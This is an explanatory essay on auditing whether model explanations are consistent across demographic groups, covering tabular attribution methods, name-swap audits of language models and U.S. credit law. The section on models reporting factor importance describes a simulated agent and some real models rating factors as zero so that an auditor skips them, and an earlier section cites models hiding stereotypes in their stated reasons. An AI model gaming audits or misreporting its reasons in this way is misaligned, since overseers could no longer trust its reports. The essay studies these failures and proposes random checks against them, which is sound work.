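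Using the same background records and the same random draws for both members of a pair removes much of the sampling noise. With separate draws, the explanations would differ even if only the group label changed and the model ignored it. The auditor can repeat the comparison with several backgrounds to see how much the result depends on them. Larger samples also reduce noise. When Caraker and colleagues explained one fixed neural network 20 times, increasing the background from 50 to 200 records reduced the share of feature pairs with an unstable order from 11 to 4 per cent. But repeated runs and larger samples take a lot of computing. A single SHAP run for 9,000 people took Hwang and colleagues about 24 hours on one graphics processor.

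### Grouping ages into bins

Explanations also depend on how the input data are coded. According to Patel, *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) showed that routine choices such as grouping ages into bins can change SHAP values substantially. Patel repeated the test on a fixed model with both SHAP and LIME, and compared each change with the variation from rerunning the method.

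Patel kept the same forest but replaced each person's age with the midpoint of a bin, using three, five or ten bins that had either equal widths or roughly equal numbers of people. With three equal-width bins, SHAP's attribution to age typically changed by 0.0215 on the probability scale, 59 times the change from a rerun. With ten bins holding roughly equal numbers of people, it changed by 0.0009, still 2.4 times the change from a rerun. LIME's attribution to age also changed under all six binnings, but only two of those changes were larger than the typical change from a rerun. Without the reruns, a researcher might have reported an effect of binning in every case.

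Only 0.8 to 5.8 per cent of people got a different predicted class, depending on the binning, while 45 to 94 per cent had an unusually large change in SHAP's attribution to age with no change of class. The top three features typically stayed the same. Patel proves that, for Kernel SHAP, binning age inside the model has exactly the same effect as changing the ages of the applicant and the background records. SHAP's attributions therefore changed more than LIME's at least partly because they correctly reflected a changed input, rather than because SHAP has a weakness that LIME lacks.

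Binning can create or hide divergence within a pair. Ages in the Adult data run from 17 to 90, so the first two of three equal-width bins have midpoints of about 29 and 54 and meet just above 41. The model treats a man of 41 and a woman of 42 as if they were 24 years apart, and a man of 20 and a woman of 41 as if they were the same age. An auditor should therefore measure how closely a pair matches on the values the model receives, as well as on the original records.

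### Retraining the model

Retraining is another source of instability. A bank that retrains its model on the same data with another random seed will usually get a slightly different model, whose attributions may differ much more. Caraker and colleagues call the order of two features unstable if the less common order occurs in more than a tenth of runs. In their experiment, redrawing the background left 11 per cent of feature pairs unstable, while retraining the neural network left 87 per cent unstable. This is probably an extreme case, because the data were measurements of breast tumours and many of the measurements nearly duplicate each other. Hwang and colleagues found that retraining generally mattered more than SHAP's sampling on their two small datasets, and less on their two large ones.

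Caraker and colleagues prove that some of this instability is unavoidable when features are ranked by overall importance, a result they call the Attribution Impossibility. A ranking is faithful if it matches the order given by the model's attributions, stable if it is the same for every retrained model, and complete if it orders every pair of features. This sense of "complete" is unrelated to attributions adding up.

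Suppose income and the debt-to-income ratio are closely correlated, and some retrained models rely more on income while others rely more on the ratio. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, say income. To be stable, it must put income first for every model, which makes it unfaithful to the models that rely more on the ratio. The proof requires only that two models order the features differently.

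Their fairness audit theorem applies this to proxies. An auditor might flag postcode as a problem if it ranks above income. If the two features are closely correlated and similarly important, an audit of a single trained model has about a 50% chance of flagging postcode. Audits of two separately trained models will then disagree about half the time.

The word "similarly" hides a difficulty. Let $\Delta$ be the average gap between the two features' importance over many retrainings, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of that gap. Caraker and colleagues show elsewhere that a retrained model reverses the average order with probability of about

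$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This is one half only when $\Delta$ is zero. The theorem's condition also allows a gap of one standard deviation, for which the formula gives 16 per cent, and two audits would then disagree about 27 per cent of the time. That is still bad for an audit, but it is not a coin flip.

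The theorem also does not apply to two people explained by one fixed model. Two auditors who study separately trained models can disagree and both be right, because one model may rely on postcode more than the other. If both study the model the bank uses, with the same method and the same random draws, they will get the same answer. Caraker and colleagues call proxy audits that use SHAP "provably unreliable" when features are closely correlated, but they prove only that a finding about one model may not hold for the next. That matters to a regulator who wants to approve a training procedure or a bank that retrains every month, but it does not explain why a man and a woman got different explanations from the same model.

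They also trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public datasets to find out how common the instability is. In 52 datasets, or 68 per cent, at least one pair of correlated features had an unstable order, meaning that at least three of the 20 models ordered the pair differently from the rest. The paper's introduction describes this as the most important feature changing in 68 per cent of datasets, a much stronger claim than the survey supports. Datasets with more features also have more pairs to check, so they are more likely to have at least one unstable pair. The rate was 35 per cent for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93 per cent for the others.

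In a separate experiment, 10 of 91 feature pairs were unstable in the Adult data and 47 of 190 in the German borrower data. Correlation alone was not enough to cause instability. Records from Lending Club, an American loan company, had three groups of correlated features but no unstable pairs, because one feature in each group was clearly more important than the others.

Retraining can change the reasons an individual receives. In a simulation with 10,000 loan applications and five correlated kinds of income, Caraker and colleagues trained 25 models and looked at 6,602 applicants who were refused. For 43 per cent of them, the main reason for refusal depended on which model the lender used.

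### Averaging over retrained models

The remedy that Caraker and colleagues propose is to train several models, average the features' importance across them, and report a tie when two features cannot be separated. Averaging over $M$ models divides the standard deviation of the gap by $\sqrt{M}$, so to keep the probability of a reversed order at 5 per cent one needs about

$$M = 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

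Ranking two features takes 68 models if the gap in their importance is a fifth of a standard deviation. If they are equally important, no number of models is enough, so the correct answer is a tie.

Averaging over 25 models reduced reversals to below 1 per cent in artificial data but worked less well in real data. Two nearly identical tumour measurements swapped places 45 per cent of the time with one model and 30 per cent of the time with averages of 25. The paper also reports a rate of zero for averages of 50, but this probably means little, because there were only 50 models to choose from and every average would have used the same ones.

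Averaging can also hide unfairness. Suppose half the retrained models give men an extra point for the same income, and the other half give women an extra point. The average shows no difference between men and women, although every model the bank could use is biased. An auditor should therefore calculate the divergence within each model before averaging over models, and report the result for the deployed model separately. Averaging can also produce an explanation that matches no single model. *EvoXplain* (2025) checks for this by collecting explanations from repeated training and testing whether they form one cluster or several, on data that include COMPAS.

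### Whether explanations are less stable for one group

If explanations are less stable for women than for men, a pair with a woman in it will contain more noise. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *GESD*, proposed a measure of this difference, called Group-level Explanation Stability Disparity. They calculated it from samples of 100 people in four steps:

1. Average each person's SHAP and LIME attributions into one list.
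2. Make altered copies of the person by adding random noise to some features and replacing others with a reference value, such as the dataset average.
3. Explain each copy in the same way, add up the absolute changes in the attributions to get $\Delta$, and calculate a stability score of $1/(1 + \Delta)$.
4. Average the scores within each group, and take the absolute difference between the two groups.

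For example, if the explanations change by 0.1 for men and 0.2 for women, the stability scores are 0.91 and 0.83 and the disparity is 0.08. Across four datasets and four training methods, the published disparities range from 0.002 to 0.07.

This measures the average change in the explanation without adjusting for how much the input changed, so it depends on people's starting values. Replacing a feature with the dataset average changes the input more for people who are further from that average. Under a group-blind linear model, explanations will therefore appear less stable for the group with more unusual members. Popoola and Sheppard say they keep the alterations small, but replacing a whole feature can be a large change.

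They also tested whether the groups' stability differed significantly in data on reoffending. One model was a logistic regression trained on reweighted data. The other was a neural network whose settings they had chosen to balance accuracy, equal approval rates and this measure. The table shows the p-values:

| Model | SHAP | LIME | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
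| Neural network | 0.25 | 0.008 | 0.002 |

LIME shows a significant difference between the groups for both models, while SHAP shows none for either. Popoola and Sheppard conclude that averaging the two methods exposes disparities SHAP alone would miss. It does for the neural network, but for the logistic regression it hides the difference LIME found. SHAP values and LIME coefficients can also be in different units, as Patel points out, so whichever method produces larger numbers will dominate the average. Nobody knows the true answer for either model, and it would be better to report the methods separately.

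Elangovan and Ting (2026) argue in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* that a claim about stability is scientifically invalid unless researchers check it with several kinds of attribution method or restrict it to what one method computes. By that standard, the table supports the claim that LIME's explanations are less stable for one group, but not that explanations in general are. Their own experiments used neural networks for reading chest X-rays.

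### Comparing mixed pairs with same-group pairs

A fairness audit can measure its own noise floor by including pairs from the same group. One way is to find sets of four similar people, two men and two women, in which the distances between people of the same sex are about equal to the distances between people of different sexes. Each set contains four mixed pairs and two same-group pairs. For any explanation divergence $D$, the excess is

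$$\text{excess} = \frac{1}{4} \sum_{\text{mixed}} D - \frac{1}{2} \sum_{\text{same group}} D.$$

Suppose two men, A and B, have (income, credit history) values of (1.1, 1.0) and (0.9, 1.0), and two women, C and D, have (1.0, 1.1) and (1.0, 0.9). If distance is the sum of the absolute differences, all six pairs are 0.2 apart. The table shows the same distance between their attributions for two familiar lenders. One scores everyone by 2 × income + credit history. The other uses that formula for men but income + 2 × credit history for women. The attributions are integrated gradients from a shared baseline of zero and include one for sex.

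| Pair | Group-blind lender | Lender with two formulas |
|---|---|---|
| A and B (men) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C and D (women) | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| A and C | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| A and D | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| B and C | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| B and D | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| **Excess** | **0** | **0.65** |

For the group-blind lender, mixed pairs and same-group pairs both diverge by 0.3 on average, so the excess is zero. In an audit of mixed pairs alone, that 0.3 might look like mild bias. For the other lender, the mixed pairs average 1.05 and the same-group pairs 0.4, so the excess is 0.65.

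A permutation test can then check whether an excess is larger than chance would produce:

1. Calculate the excess for each set and average over all the sets.
2. In each set, relabel two of the four people at random as men and the other two as women, without changing their records or explanations.
3. Recalculate the average excess, and repeat this several thousand times.
4. Take the share of all labellings, including the true one, whose average excess is at least as large as the true one.

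That share is the p-value. Four people can be divided into two pairs in only three ways. If sex made no difference and the four people were otherwise interchangeable, each division would be equally likely, so a single set can never give a p-value below one third. In the example with two formulas, the true division gives an excess of 0.65 and the other two give −0.325 each, so the p-value is exactly one third. With five sets, if the true division gives the largest excess in all of them, the exact p-value is $1/3^5$, or about 0.004. The calculation takes little compute because it doesn't require rerunning the model or the attribution method.

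Because each set contains only similar people, this test can catch some bias that Wang and colleagues' MMD test misses, such as the bias in the bank's formula that depended on both sex and home ownership. If the auditor matched on home ownership, each set would contain only homeowners or only renters, and the explanations would differ more within mixed pairs than within same-group pairs.

Within a set, the mixed pairs and the same-group pairs must differ in similar features, as well as by the same average distance. If the mixed pairs differ mostly in income, and the same-group pairs mostly in something the model ignores, even a group-blind model will show an excess. An auditor can check for this by calculating the excess on the input features instead of the attributions. It should be near zero for each feature. The attributions for everyone in a set must also use the same baseline, background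 data and random draws. Suitable sets may be hard to find in small datasets such as the German credit records, where even ordinary pairs are poorly matched.

Unequal stability can also create an excess. Suppose men's and women's attributions to income have the same average, but contain normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 for men and 3 for women. The average absolute difference is then 1.13 between two men and 3.39 between two women, which average to 2.26. Between a man and a woman it is 2.52, an excess of 0.26 even though neither sex gets more credit for income on average. Squaring the differences before averaging removes this effect, because same-group pairs then average (2 + 18)/2 = 10 and mixed pairs average 1 + 9 = 10. But the squared version will also miss a model that deliberately weighs income erratically for women and consistently for men. The auditor should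 therefore report the results for pairs of men and pairs of women separately, so that a difference in stability is visible.

An excess that remains after these checks is evidence that explanations depend on group membership or on something correlated with it. A second run that also matches on postcode can help separate the two. If the excess disappears, it probably came from a postcode penalty, while an excess due to separate formulas for the two groups should remain. The auditor should report the size of the excess, in points of credit score, along with its p-value. Auditors of language models need a similar floor, based on how much neutral rewording changes an answer. Popoola and Sheppard note in their survey that someone can deliberately make SHAP or LIME attributions look harmless, and no such floor helps against this.

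## Swapping names and demographic details in language model audits

Text has no single field for sex or race, so auditors of language models edit the words instead. They change "he" to "she", replace a name, or add a phrase such as "a Black male", and leave the rest of the text unchanged. These edits isolate the attribute less cleanly than flipping a single field would, because one word can signal several things at once and a language model may change its answer after almost any edit.

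### Word attributions for male and female sentences

Attribution methods work on text much as they do on tables, giving each word a number. In *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) built a dataset, GECO, to check whether those numbers are correct. They took 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries of popular books and wrote male, female and non-binary versions of each. For example, "She touches the heart of her Aunt" becomes "He touches the heart of his Uncle". In a second set, they changed only the words for the subject, so "Aunt" stays the same.

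The model's task is to tell the versions apart. Only the gendered words differ, so a correct explanation should attribute the model's answer to those words. Wilming and colleagues tested this on BERT, an older language model, after retraining different parts of it. The retrained models were about equally accurate, but their explanations were better when the retraining included the embedding layers, which turn words into numbers. Explanations that attribute the answer to other words may reflect associations from BERT's original training text, which included, for example, old novels that gave men and women different roles.

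In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) used GECO to test whether attribution methods work equally well for both genders. They also used COMPAS records written out as text and 1,675 pairs of sentences about stereotypes. The team explained the predictions of five language models with six methods, including SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients, and scored the explanations on seven measures of quality. Four measured faithfulness, for example by removing the words with the highest attributions and recording how far the prediction moved. Two measured complexity, and one measured how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly.

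The researchers made 5,040 comparisons between male and female inputs, counting repeated runs. The difference was statistically significant in 72.4 per cent of them, and in 54.8 per cent it was also at least 0.2 standard deviations. They call an effect of that size considerable, but 0.2 is the usual threshold for a small one. The gaps remained when they trained two of the models from scratch on GECO alone, so biased training text cannot be the whole cause.

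Dhaini and colleagues conclude that the explanation methods are mainly responsible. But they also found that, for a given model, different methods often agreed on which gender had the more faithful explanations, which suggests that the models matter too. English grammar may be part of the reason. "Her" corresponds to both "him" and "his", so male and female pronouns don't match one to one, and a classifier could learn to recognise the male and female versions in different ways.

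These results are quality gaps of the kind described earlier, and they do not show that a model weighs words differently for men and women. Neither study tested explanation consistency directly. A direct test would use a task where gender should not matter, such as sorting job applications, and compare the attributions to the words that both versions share.

### What a name signals

Name-swapping audits go back to a field experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), who sent employers fictitious résumés under racially suggestive names and got more replies to those with white-sounding names. A name also suggests class and culture. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) adds that a model may link a surname with an elite university without favouring that surname in a later decision, so an auditor has to test the decision itself.

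*AgentFairBench* (2026), a benchmark for discrimination by AI agents, checks what its names suggest to language models. One model associated 93 per cent of the Black-coded names with lower status, a Qwen model associated none of them with it, and no model associated any White-coded name with it. If a model treats two applicants differently, it may therefore be responding to class as well as race. To separate the two, an auditor would have to vary race while holding perceived status fixed. The usual way of choosing names may make this harder. According to *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), the sociologist Gaddis found that people perceive a name as less strongly racial if it is common among highly educated mothers of that race. An auditor who picks only the most recognisably Black names will therefore tend to get names that also suggest less education.

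Audits that use cues other than names can reach different conclusions. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three models 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. They signalled the user's race in four ways: a note giving the user's name, a note stating the user's race, a question written in African American English, or an earlier conversation with a user of that race. For each request, they measured how far the cue shifted the model's answer from its answer with no cue, and then correlated these shifts.

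When the type of cue was the same, the shifts in answers for Black and white users had a correlation of about 0.98. The correlation was only about 0.66 between different types of cue for the same race, so the type of cue affected the answers more than the race it signalled. For names, the correlation between the races was about 0.99, which suggests that adding any name shifts the answers in much the same way. Names also produced little or no average difference between Black and white users, while dialect and stated race often produced one. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, some cues favoured Black users and others favoured white users.

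An audit that finds no effect of names may have missed bias that another cue would reveal. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a preregistered study by Vohra and Ravikiran in which applications for jobs, loans and medical triage differed only by name. None of the 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing, and the choice between having the model rate applicants and having it rank them had effects about as large as the demographic ones. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) points out that such a weak result can also mean the models barely detected what the names were meant to signal.

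Deleting names does not remove cues to ethnicity and gender either. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised résumés written for Singapore. The languages a candidate spoke helped the models infer ethnicity, and hobbies helped them infer gender. Résumés associated with Chinese and Caucasian men did better than those associated with Malay and Indian women. These details are proxies, and a name swap leaves them in place, just as changing only the protected attribute leaves a postcode unchanged.

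### Explanations that a model writes itself

A language model can also explain its answers in ordinary sentences. These explanations are not feature attributions and have no equivalent of completeness, so an auditor cannot check that the stated reasons account for the output. Those reasons may not be what caused the answer. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models often justify stereotyped answers without mentioning the stereotype.

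*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) compares the explanations that five models wrote for 80 scenarios in hiring, medical triage, credit and law. Each scenario had two versions that differed only in a demographic detail such as a name, which gave 400 pairs of explanations. Because each scenario stated the decision and the model only had to justify it, the study measures how models write about different people but cannot show why a model would decide against one of them.

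Veldanda scored the explanations on eight measures, including length, number of distinct reasons, emotional tone, hedging and reading level, and took the absolute difference between the two scores in each pair. The average difference in length was 30 words and the median was 13.5. All eight measures showed significant disparities, with p-values below $10^{-62}$.

Those p-values are much weaker evidence than they seem. They come from a test of whether the typical absolute difference is above zero, and it is above zero whenever two texts differ at all on that measure. Explanations for two white men with different names would probably pass the same test. The study included no such pairs, so it cannot show how much of the 30-word difference is related to group membership.

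Signed differences are better evidence because random variation tends to cancel out. Explanations for women were on average 17.3 words longer than those for men and gave 1.25 more reasons. Explanations for Muslims gave 1.55 fewer reasons than those for Christians, but the 40 pairs compared came from only eight scenarios. For racial minorities, the average difference in length was 2.2 words, which was not significant. Four of the 25 signed differences that Veldanda reports were significant at the 0.05 level, while chance alone would produce about one.

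Qwen3 32B's explanations for the two people in a pair differed in length by an average of 74 words, compared with 12.6 for Llama 3.3 70B. Qwen sometimes wrote fewer than ten words about one person and several paragraphs about the other. This could be partly a technical artefact, because Veldanda limited responses to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) and removed any private reasoning that Qwen produced before its answer. If that reasoning counted towards the limit, it could have left little room for the explanation, regardless of whom it described.

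Telling the models to ignore personal characteristics, or to give everyone equally detailed explanations, did not significantly reduce the differences in length, tone or hedging. Veldanda suggests that training has built these inequalities into the models. But if most of the variation is an ordinary response to changed wording, a fairness instruction would probably not remove it either.

### Changed answers and drifting explanations in medicine

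In *Beyond Accuracy*, Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) let six models choose their own answers to 150 questions from American medical licensing exams. They gave the models each question as written, then with each of six openings that described a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman. The answer changed from the original in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons, or 20.3 per cent. The paper's rates for individual models average 36 per cent. That average should match the overall rate, because every model had the same number of comparisons, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

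They also measured how much the explanations drifted. A separate program turned each of the seven explanations for a question into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the drift score is one minus the average similarity between them:

$$\mathrm{EDD} = 1 - \frac{1}{21} \sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j),$$

where $e_i$ is the list for explanation $i$ and the sum runs over all 21 pairs. A score of 0 means that all seven lists point in the same direction.

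Explanations drifted even when answers did not change. The model gave the same answer to all seven versions of one question, and the drift score was 0.22. In another question, the answer changed for four of the six demographic versions, but the score was only slightly higher, at 0.26. Deb Purkayastha and colleagues warn that high drift does not prove bias, because some changes may reflect clinically relevant reasoning, and that stable explanations can still contain stereotypes. For example, an added clause saying that a Black patient will not take medication could matter a great deal to a doctor but barely change a score based on the whole text.

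The edits were often clumsy. The program gave the added person the age 45 unless it recognised an age at the start of the question. In the second example, this produced a 45-year-old man who "presents with" a 25-year-old woman. The first example was about a study's statistics and had no patient to describe. Some models may have changed their answers because the question no longer made sense.

The study also lacked a neutral edit, such as an opening that mentioned the weather, and the models' settings allowed random variation between runs. The researchers ran each question ten times, so they could have counted how often answers changed with no edit. Without that number, it is unclear how many of the 1,097 changes came from race or sex. They fairly describe the method as a stress test rather than a clean causal test.

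### When a model reports that gender did not matter

Auditors can also ask models to give their reasons as numbers, which are easier to check. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, asked five models to answer questions and rate the importance of each factor from 0 to 1. They then changed one factor at a time and recorded whether the answer changed.

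In one question, Helen and John are interviewed for an engineering job. Helen does badly on the mathematics questions, while John does very well and gets the job. When asked who is good at mathematics, the model answers John.

| Factor | Importance the model reported | Did changing it change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.0 | Yes |
| Behaviour | 1.0 | No |
| Context | 0.7 | No |
| Qualifications | 0.0 | Yes |
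| Wording of the question | 0.1 | Yes |

Zhang and colleagues present this as a misleading report that hides the role of gender, but the model may simply have read the passage correctly. Their method for these questions swaps the demographic details between the two people. If the swap makes Helen the one who did well, a model that reads the passage correctly should change its answer to Helen. Gender then affects the answer only by identifying which person succeeded, and the model may have been right to give it no importance as a reason. A better test would check whether the model still picks the person who did well after the swap. The same doubt applies to their wider finding that models often under-report identity on this benchmark.

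Suppose an auditor can check only a few factors and picks the ones a model rates as important. The model loses points when its rating differs from the measured effect, and because the measurements are noisy, even an honest rating loses some. The model loses no points on a factor it rates zero, because the auditor never checks it. A simulated agent that maximised its score under this rule rated 36.9 per cent of the factors as zero to avoid checks. When the auditor set aside a tenth of the checks for factors chosen regardless of their ratings, about 98 per cent of the agent's ratings were truthful.

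Real models made the same choices when the researchers showed them the expected rewards, but made them much less often when they had to work out the incentives themselves. A fairness audit should therefore test the effect of sex and race every time, even when no explanation mentions them.

### How to compare two written explanations

Comparing written explanations word for word would penalise harmless differences, such as different pronouns. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) address this problem for answers in general. They built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender and labelled each pair by whether the difference should affect a correct answer. For example, the correct answer to a question about medical screening might differ for men and women, but the answer to a question about a CV should not.

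In one study, standard reinforcement learning raised the overall quality of answers but widened the differences in quality between groups. This training rewards a model for earning high scores from a reward model, a program trained to predict which answers people prefer. To narrow the differences, the researchers tried training models to earn equal scores on both prompts of a pair where race or gender should not matter. But their reward model gave the same answer a higher score when the prompt described a white or male person. One of their training methods therefore rewrites the answer for the man so that it refers to a woman, then compares its score with that of the original answer for the woman, using the same prompt for both. Any remaining gap then comes from the answers, not from the reward model's response to the prompt.

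An auditor could also swap names and demographic details to compare a model's explanations. Giving one group consistently worse explanations is unfair in itself if it leaves that group less able to understand or challenge a decision. But it isn't evidence that the model reached the decision differently. To test that, the auditor has to edit the input and see whether the decision changes.

### Neutral rewording as the comparison

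Every demographic edit also changes the wording, so Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that an audit should compare the edit's effect with that of a neutral edit. They took 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's gender should not matter and swapped all the gendered words. A model with 8 billion parameters changed its answer to 14.9 per cent of the questions. They also had another model paraphrase one sentence in each question, changing about as many words as the gender swap had. The paraphrases changed 14.1 per cent of the answers. The difference is about seven questions and could easily be due to chance.

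For a model with 70 billion parameters, the rates were 7.4 and 6.0 per cent, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.038). Reporting only the 7.4 per cent rate would have greatly exaggerated the effect of gender.

Matching the size of the edit matters because larger changes in wording have larger effects. When Yang and colleagues increased the share of changed words from 5 to 60 per cent, the share of answers that changed on one medical task rose from 6 to 14 per cent. Measuring only the random variation between runs is also insufficient. In 24 tests on patient descriptions, 14 edits changed the output more than random variation did, but 12 of those 14 had no significantly larger effect than a paraphrase.

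Yang and colleagues revisited MedPerturb, an earlier study that found models were sensitive to patients' gender and style of writing. They applied five measures to each of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model. Only 5 of the 120 results were significant, all for one model and all for adding colourful language, so none involved gender. They also reanalysed DiscrimEval, a set of hypothetical decisions about people that Anthropic researchers published in 2023. None of its 14 demographic comparisons exceeded the paraphrase baseline, although some effects looked large on their own.

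The method can find an effect when there is one. When the question was whether the patient was male, swapping gender changed 87 and 96 per cent of the two models' answers. In a subtler test, models read 4,472 short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Changing a man to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, enough to reduce a 50 per cent chance to 38 per cent. This rarely changed the models' answers because they were usually so confident. An audit that counted only changed answers would have found almost no effect, since the gender swap changed just 0.7 percentage points more answers than paraphrasing did.

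The direction of a change matters as well as its size. Suppose rewording moves an applicant's score up or down by one point at random, while changing a man to a woman always lowers it by one point. The average size of the change is the same for both edits, so a test that compares only sizes would miss the bias. But the random changes average out across applicants, while the change from man to woman lowers the average score by one point.

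A null result means only that the test could not distinguish the effect of the demographic edit from that of a paraphrase. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some of their medical datasets were small. They also acknowledge that a paraphrase can accidentally change the meaning of a case, which raises the baseline and makes real bias harder to detect.

Audits of written explanations need a comparison within the same group, much as audits of tabular data do. The auditor would ask for explanations of the same man's case in two neutral wordings, measure how much the explanations differ, and check whether explanations for a man and a woman differ more. The audit should also report the direction of the differences, such as who gets fewer reasons or a harsher tone. Until researchers make such comparisons, the 30-word differences in Veldanda's study and the drift scores in the clinical study could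 mostly reflect how sensitive the models are to wording.

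## Whether different reasons for the same decision are unfair

A score can show that two explanations differ, but whether the difference is wrong depends on what a lender owes applicants and, in the United States, also on the law.

Popoola and Sheppard's moral argument draws on the principle that like cases deserve like treatment, Leventhal's consistency rule, and John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*. They conclude that equal decisions are not enough if the lender reached them by different standards. The bank in the example scores men by 2 × income + credit history and women by income + 2 × credit history. A man and a woman who each have income 1 and credit history 1 both score 3 and both get loans. On this argument the bank has still wronged the woman, because it used her sex to decide how much her income counted.

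But she did get the loan, so her complaint needs explaining. One answer is that her approval is evidence that someone else is wronged. For instance, a woman at (2, 0) would score lower than a man with the same finances. This is a good reason to investigate, but it makes unequal reasoning a warning sign of unequal outcomes rather than a wrong in itself.

The stronger answer is that the bank demeans her, whatever the result, by treating her sex as relevant to what counts as merit. People can reasonably disagree. The women's formula is not harsher overall, since a woman at (0, 2) scores 4 and a man with the same values scores 2. Someone who thinks discrimination means treating people worse might call the bank arbitrary but not discriminatory.

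### Different facts or different standards

Popoola and Sheppard open with an example in which a lender approves two applicants with nearly identical finances, one mainly for credit score and income, the other mainly for employment history and collateral. The lender may have applied different weights to the same facts, which the moral argument condemns. But a single formula can also produce different reasons when the two files have different strengths.

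Suppose a lender scores everyone by 2 × income + credit history. A man at (1.5, 0) and a woman at (0, 3) both score 3, his entirely from income and hers entirely from credit history. Their CEC score is 0.71. Neither has a complaint about unequal standards, because each would have scored the same as a member of the other sex. The man and woman at the bank with two formulas have a much stronger complaint, but their CEC score is only 0.32, or 0.16 if the attributions come from a single model that takes sex as an input.

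Changing only the sex recorded in the woman's file can separate these cases. If her income then counts for more, the standard depends on sex. If nothing changes, the original explanations differ because of other facts in the two files, or because of noise.

Those facts may include a proxy, and then it is less clear what "the same standard" means. A penalty for living in a particular postcode applies to everyone who lives there, so it is formally one standard, but it may fall almost entirely on black applicants. American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, from disparate impact, which means using a neutral rule that falls more heavily on one group without adequate justification.

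### What the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids

Popoola and Sheppard claim that giving two people the same outcome for different reasons is disparate treatment under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. They write that the Act's prohibition "maps precisely onto Regime B", their category for pairs with the same prediction but different reasoning. Their example is a lender that judges men mainly on credit score and women mainly on employment history. They quote neither the Act nor its regulation, and their reference for the Act is an entry in an encyclopedia of women in American politics.

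The Act makes it unlawful to discriminate against a credit applicant on the basis of race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age in any aspect of a credit transaction. Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers for most lenders, sets out the details. It defines discrimination as treating an applicant "less favorably than other applicants", according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The ban extends to the criteria a lender uses to evaluate creditworthiness, according to the official commentary in the CFPB's *§ 1002.4 General rules*. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) restates the rule that credit scoring systems may not use any protected characteristic except age as a variable.

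Popoola and Sheppard's example is therefore well supported. A lender that weighs credit score for men and employment history for women is using sex as a criterion. The CFPB writes that directly considering a protected characteristic when evaluating an application would typically be disparate treatment.

The claim that regime B precisely matches disparate treatment is wrong, however. Regime B includes pairs for which a group-blind model gives different explanations only because the two people differ. Disparate treatment also occurs outside regime B, since its most obvious victims are people a lender rejected under a harsher standard.

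The law is also unclear on whether the lender treated the approved applicant less favourably if she got the same loan at the same rate. She could argue that it did if women faced a harsher standard, because Regulation B counts standards of creditworthiness as part of the transaction. The argument is weaker at the bank with two formulas, where the women's formula helps some women and hurts others. No court or regulator appears to have decided whether unequal reasoning alone breaks the law when the decisions and terms are equal.

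### What an attribution gap could prove

If a model takes sex as an input, an investigator hardly needs attributions to find the problem, because the list of variables already shows it. Attributions might still help show how much sex affected the decisions, and for which people. If sex is not an input, the model applies the same formula to everyone, and the legal question is usually whether some other feature is a proxy for sex.

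Under the 2026 commentary, a neutral criterion is unlawful only if the lender designed or applied it as a proxy "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people because of a protected characteristic. Attributions can show that postcode lowered black applicants' scores, but not why the lender included postcode.

Proxies can easily arise without any such intention. Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, imagine loan clerks who set interest rates by salary and race:

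$$\text{rate} = \beta_0 - \text{salary} - \text{race}.$$

Here $\beta_0$ is a base rate, and race has a positive value for white applicants and a negative one for everyone else. A bank trains a model on these decisions but leaves race out, as the law requires. If postcode has a correlation of $r$ with race and none with salary, and all the variables are on the same scale, the model learns

$$\text{rate} = \beta_0 - \text{salary} - r \times \text{postcode}.$$

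When postcode and race have a correlation of 0.5, the model gives postcode half the weight that the clerks gave to race, although nobody at the bank chose to use postcode that way. Grabowicz and colleagues call this induced discrimination. They add that legal systems also consider what decision-makers knew and intended, and that for a model, these intentions are reflected in the training objective, the methods and the choice of features.

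An audit might therefore matter partly because of what the lender learns from it. A bank that learns that postcode is standing in for race, and keeps using it without a business reason, may find it harder to deny intent later, though this is an inference, not settled law. Industry groups asked the CFPB to confirm that statistical imbalances alone cannot establish disparate treatment. The CFPB declined, saying that courts are best placed to judge what evidence is enough. There is no official threshold for an attribution gap either. A lender's lawyers would presumably ask whether explanations for two men with similar finances differ just as much.

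### The duty to give reasons

When a lender refuses an application, the Act entitles the applicant to specific reasons, and Regulation B requires them to reflect the factors the lender actually considered or scored. If the lender uses a scoring system, the official commentary allows it to report the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below either the average for all applicants or the average for those who only just passed. These two baselines, neither of which is specific to the applicant's sex or race, can produce different reasons for the same person.

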